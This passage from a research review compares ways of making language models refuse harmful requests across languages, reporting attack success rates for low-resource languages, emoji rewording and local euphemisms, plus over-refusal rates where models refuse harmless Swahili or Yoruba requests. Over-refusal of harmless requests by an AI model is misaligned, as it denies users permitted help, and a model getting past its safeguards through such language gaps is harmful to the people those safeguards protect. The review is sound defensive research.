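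Olmo is the exception, and its attack success rate in Amharic quadrupled. This may be because it produced little meaningful Amharic before training and then learned to answer without learning to refuse. After training, it refused none of the harmless Amharic requests that the judge could score.

Over-refusal also shifted towards some low-resource languages. The share of harmless requests that Apertus refused fell from 20.8% to 6.2% in English but rose from zero to 27.3% in Yoruba. Olmo's rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili. In some languages the judge could score fewer than 30 answers, so individual rates are rough, but an average over 60 languages would hide such changes.

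Using local names instead of generic terms changed which requests succeeded more than it changed how many did. In a comparison covering 12 languages and two untrained models, the two versions' success rates were within about three percentage points of each other. But fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. Training data made only from translations would miss some of these failures to refuse.

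Some larger models do not need this training, but without it a larger model is not always safer than a smaller one. Qwen3.5-27B had an attack success rate of 0.4% on the translated HarmBench requests and refused 3.5% of the harmless requests. Olmo 3.1 32B, which is slightly larger, had an attack success rate of 0% on the original English requests but 13.7% on the translated ones.

### Matching the model's English preferences

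A different approach is to change the training objective. DPO compares a good answer with a bad one in each language separately, whereas *MPO* uses the model's preferences in a dominant language, usually English, as the target for the others. The reward gap measures how strongly the model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one:

$$G_L = R(x_L, y_L^{+}) - R(x_L, y_L^{-})$$

Here *x*<sub>L</sub> is a request in language *L*, and both answers are also in *L*. Suppose the English answers score 6 and 1, a gap of 5, while their Javanese translations score 4 and 3, a gap of 1. MPO trains the model to bring the Javanese gap closer to 5, and adds a term that limits how much the model's existing abilities change.

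MPO can only be as good as the English preferences it copies, and it needs both safe and unsafe answers in every training language. Qin and colleagues estimate that they spent $1,200 generating these pairs with GPT-4o. When they used Qwen3-32B instead, Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate after MPO was 13.0% rather than 9.1% on requests from PKU-SafeRLHF.

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models for consistency across languages without using answers in low-resource languages. According to Qin and colleagues, the method still depends heavily on English answers.

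### Learning from the model's own English behaviour

Qin and colleagues train a model by self-distillation, without prepared answers. One copy of the model, the student, receives only a request in, say, Bengali. A second copy, the teacher, receives the same request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's, while the teacher stays frozen.

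For an answer *y* with *T* tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde{w}_t \, D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_S(\cdot \mid x_L, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x_L, x_{\text{English}}, c, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>T</sub> are the student's and teacher's probabilities, *c* is the instruction, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart the two distributions are. The answer can come from the student (the on-policy version) or from the teacher (off-policy).

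The weights concentrate the training on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\big(1 - p_S(y^{*}_t)\big)$$

*H*<sub>t</sub> is the teacher's uncertainty, measured as the entropy over its 32 most probable tokens, and *y*\*<sub>t</sub> is its top choice. If the first factor is 0.9 for the word "cannot" and the student gives that word a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For a comma with a first factor of 0.5 and a student probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so "cannot" counts about 14 times as much as the comma. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the answer.

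Qin and colleagues trained on XSafety requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail for ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), MPO and the on-policy version of self-distillation (SD). Harmful and incoherent answers both count as successful attacks.

| Language | Qwen3-8B, before | SFT | MPO | SD | Llama 3 8B, before | SFT | MPO | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
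| English | 13.7% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Arabic | 12.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | 22.2% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 3.8% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| Italian | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 22.5% | 3.5% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Korean | 13.3% | 5.7% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Thai | 9.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0.6% | 14.9% | 1.9% |
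| Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% | 72.4% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 50.8% | 14.9% | 4.1% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% | 22.9% | 16.8% | 39.4% | 6.3% | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| Average of all ten | 21.7% | 17.1% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 21.2% | 8.5% | 11.8% | 2.0% |

Qwen3's Swahili failure rate stayed near 95% under SFT, DPO, and five methods related to DPO. Most of these failures were probably incoherent answers, with at most about 8% harmful before training. After self-distillation, 6.7% of its Swahili answers were harmful and another 61.0% were incoherent, so the improvement came mainly from more coherent answers. In one example from Qin and colleagues, the trained model reasons correctly in English that a request may be harmful, then writes an unintelligible Swahili answer.

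Llama 3's result is more convincing because its Swahili rate fell to 4.1% without any Swahili training data. Qin and colleagues describe incoherent answers as negligible outside Qwen's Swahili results. But the untrained Llama gave many invalid Swahili answers in the teacher-distillation study, so part of the drop may also come from the model getting better at Swahili.

Self-distillation barely affected Llama's general ability. Its score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2%, and its mathematics score rose from 56.0% to 58.1%. SFT cut the knowledge score to 17.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request lowered the score almost as much, to 18.6%. These tests do not measure over-refusal, which is a particular concern here because all the training requests came from a safety dataset.

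The advantage over other methods also depends on the judge. On the PKU-SafeRLHF requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, Qwen3's attack success rate was 9.1% after MPO and 7.6% after on-policy self-distillation. With GPT-5.5 judging the same answers, the rates were 5.3% and 4.2%. Annotators confirmed a sample of GPT-4o's labels, but they read the answers in English translation, so they could have missed errors specific to Swahili or Bengali.

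Self-distillation needs good translations of the requests and a model that already refuses well in English. Training Llama with it took 2.1 hours on one GPU, about twice as long as with SFT. With only 30 minutes of training, however, it reached an average rate of 2.7% on MultiJail, compared with 12.3% for SFT and 11.1% for DPO.

### Training at a language-neutral layer

Yang and colleagues use a pattern like the one in Sarvam-30B, where languages had more in common in the middle layers than in the last ones. Near the input, the model should represent an Amharic sentence meaning "the tea is hot" much like other Amharic sentences. In the middle layers, it should represent the sentence much like its translations, and nearer the output the languages separate again.

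To find the most language-neutral layer, they compute two silhouette scores at each layer *l*. One groups hidden states by meaning and the other by language. They choose the layer where the difference is largest:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l}\big(S_{\text{meaning}}(l) - S_{\text{language}}(l)\big)$$

If the scores for meaning and language were 0.1 and 0.5 at layer 4, 0.4 and 0.1 at layer 14, and 0.2 and 0.4 at layer 30, the method would choose layer 14. It did choose layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it chose layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

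Yang and colleagues then train a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the hidden states at that layer. Finally, they use KTO to train the whole model to answer with the classifier's score as an extra input. KTO is a preference method that needs only individual answers labelled good or bad, not pairs of answers. All the training data is in English, Chinese and Korean.

These are attack success rates in two languages that were absent from the training data:

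| Base model | Requests | Language | Before | KTO alone | MPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | Bengali | 39% | 9% | 14% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | Swahili | 46% | 19% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | Bengali | 65% | 15% | 19% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | Swahili | 58% | 25% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiJail | Bengali | 27% | 11% | 16% | 5% |
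| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiJail | Swahili | 56% | 57% | 46% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | Bengali | 52% | 28% | 32% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | Swahili | 86% | 73% | 72% | 25% |

LASA's advantage is largest in Swahili and much smaller in Bengali, where KTO alone did slightly better in one case. Tokenizers split Bengali more heavily than Swahili, yet Bengali had the lower rate after LASA in three of the four comparisons. The splitting evidently did not stop refusals from carrying over.

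The choice of layer seems to matter. The average attack success rate was 2.8% with the classifier at the chosen layer and 8.0% with it at Llama's last layer, which was worse than the 4.4% for KTO alone. Replacing KTO with SFT or another preference method changed the average by little more than a percentage point.

The method still depends on how well the model understands the language. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier recognised harmful Swahili requests better in models that scored higher on a Swahili knowledge test, though the gains shrank among the highest-scoring models. A curve fitted the results very closely (*R*² = 0.988), though it had three adjustable constants. These results give some support to the view that too little pre-training text limits refusals.

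Yang and colleagues tested Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, and average rates stayed around 4%. General ability hardly changed, although Qwen2.5's multilingual conversation score fell from 61.1 to 59.4. That conversation test would detect refusals of everyday questions, but not refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Such refusals are a real risk because the classifier scores every request as harmful or benign and the model learns to follow that score.

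LASA is also weaker against indirect wording. In tests on requests written partly in emoji, it reduced the attack success rate from 29% to 3% when the emoji closely matched the words they replaced. When readers had to infer the meaning, it reduced the rate only from 33% to 11%, while a simpler preference method reached 4%. Local euphemisms could cause similar problems.

### Retraining shared safety pathways

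Miao and colleagues train a much smaller part of the model. They first look for "safety neurons", individual values inside a layer that strongly influence refusals of harmful requests but affect ordinary answers less. They then connect neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one noticeably changes the other. These connections form the safety pathways for a language, and those that also occur in English are its shared pathways.

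To check that the pathways matter, the researchers replaced the neurons' values with their averages on harmless requests:

| Model | Requests | Unmodified | Random neurons replaced | All pathways replaced | Shared pathways replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 31.4% | 31.2–34.3% | 60.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | 43.9% | 41.1–41.2% | 61.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | AdvBench | 32.5% | 32.3–32.7% | 82.7% | 91.7% |
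| Qwen3 8B | MultiJail | 43.9% | 44.1–45.1% | 77.4% | 79.0% |

The values are attack success rates outside English. They support the idea that refusals in English and other languages rely partly on the same mechanism, which fits the earlier findings on the refusal direction. Qwen's results are puzzling because replacing only the shared pathways did more damage than replacing all of them. Random neurons are also a weak control, because the pathway neurons were chosen for their large influence and disabling them may disrupt the model's answers in other ways too.

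Miao and colleagues then used English as the reference language and trained only the pathway parameters, less than 1% of the model. For Gemma 2 9B, the average attack success rate on MultiJail in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili fell from 12.3% to 2.3%. It was 7.4% with MPO and 3.3% with SS-Neuron, which targets individual safety neurons instead of pathways. In Bengali, the pathway method and SS-Neuron were nearly equal at 4.1%, so connecting the neurons into pathways added little there. In Swahili, the pathway method did better, at 2.9% compared with 5.4% for SS-Neuron.

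Miao and colleagues report that the model largely kept its general abilities. Over-refusal is a separate concern, because training that routes more requests through a refusal pathway could also make the model refuse harmless ones.

### Filters and translation outside the model

A guard classifier is a separate model that flags harmful requests and answers. It leaves the chat model's abilities intact, but users experience every false alarm as an over-refusal. PolyGuard and CultureGuard supply multilingual training data for such classifiers, some of it adapted to local cultures.

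Guard classifiers can have the same language gap as chat models. To check its own judging, *How I Aligned Your Model* compared the labels of Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, with those of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a larger classifier from OpenAI. Chance-corrected agreement on answers to harmful requests was 0.53 in English, 0.40 in high-resource languages, 0.35 in medium-resource ones and 0.31 in low-resource ones. The larger model was also much stricter and often flagged partly compliant answers that Llama Guard accepted. Without native speakers' labels for these answers, it is unclear which model made more mistakes, but a developer could not treat the two as interchangeable in low-resource languages.

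A chat model can check its own answers without an extra classifier, but the results are erratic. In Qin and colleagues' tests, self-checking lowered Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 69.5% to 14.3% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 6.3% in Javanese. It also raised the rate from 10.8% to 42.5% in Thai, from 14.0% to 28.3% in Bengali and from 2.5% to 14.6% in English. These increases, and a similar one that Atil and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5 7B, make self-checking a poor safeguard for small models.

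Translating a request into English first should help if the model refuses well in English. The teacher in self-distillation gives a rough idea of how much this helps, because it receives the English version and reasons in English before answering. The table shows average attack success rates on MultiJail with no training.

| Model | Original request only | With the English version and English reasoning |
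|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 5.7% |

This is close to the best case for translation, because MultiJail's requests were written in English and the teacher is given the originals. A real service would have to translate from the user's language and could lose the harmful meaning, as in the "warm a car" mistranslation. A classifier given only the translation could not detect the harm. The risk is greatest in languages that machine translation handles poorly and for local expressions with no direct English equivalent. Checking the original request as well would catch some of these cases, if the classifier works in that language.

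### Matched comparisons

Four of the studies compare their method with MPO, which makes it a common reference point. All rates below are for MultiJail. Each row uses a single base model, set of languages and judge, but these differ between studies.

| Study | Base model | Before | MPO | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
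| Qin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Miao and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 12.3% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

MPO comes second in every row, but each row comes from researchers who were promoting another method and probably put more effort into tuning their own. The results for MPO vary widely, from a slight increase in failures to a reduction of three quarters. The increase came from a publicly released model, while Qin and colleagues trained their own MPO models on different data. The table is reasonable evidence that the newer methods can beat MPO, but it doesn't show how they rank against each other.

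Any such ranking has to include over-refusal, as one result in *How I Aligned Your Model* shows. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the European dataset RefusEU had an average rate of 0.0% in languages other than English, which beat the templates. But RefusEU has no harmless questions, so a model could reach that score by refusing far too much.

The choice of languages also limits what these comparisons can show about token splitting. All four studies include Bengali and Thai, but only the template study includes Amharic. None includes Khmer, Lao or Burmese, so it remains unknown whether any of these methods would work for those three languages.
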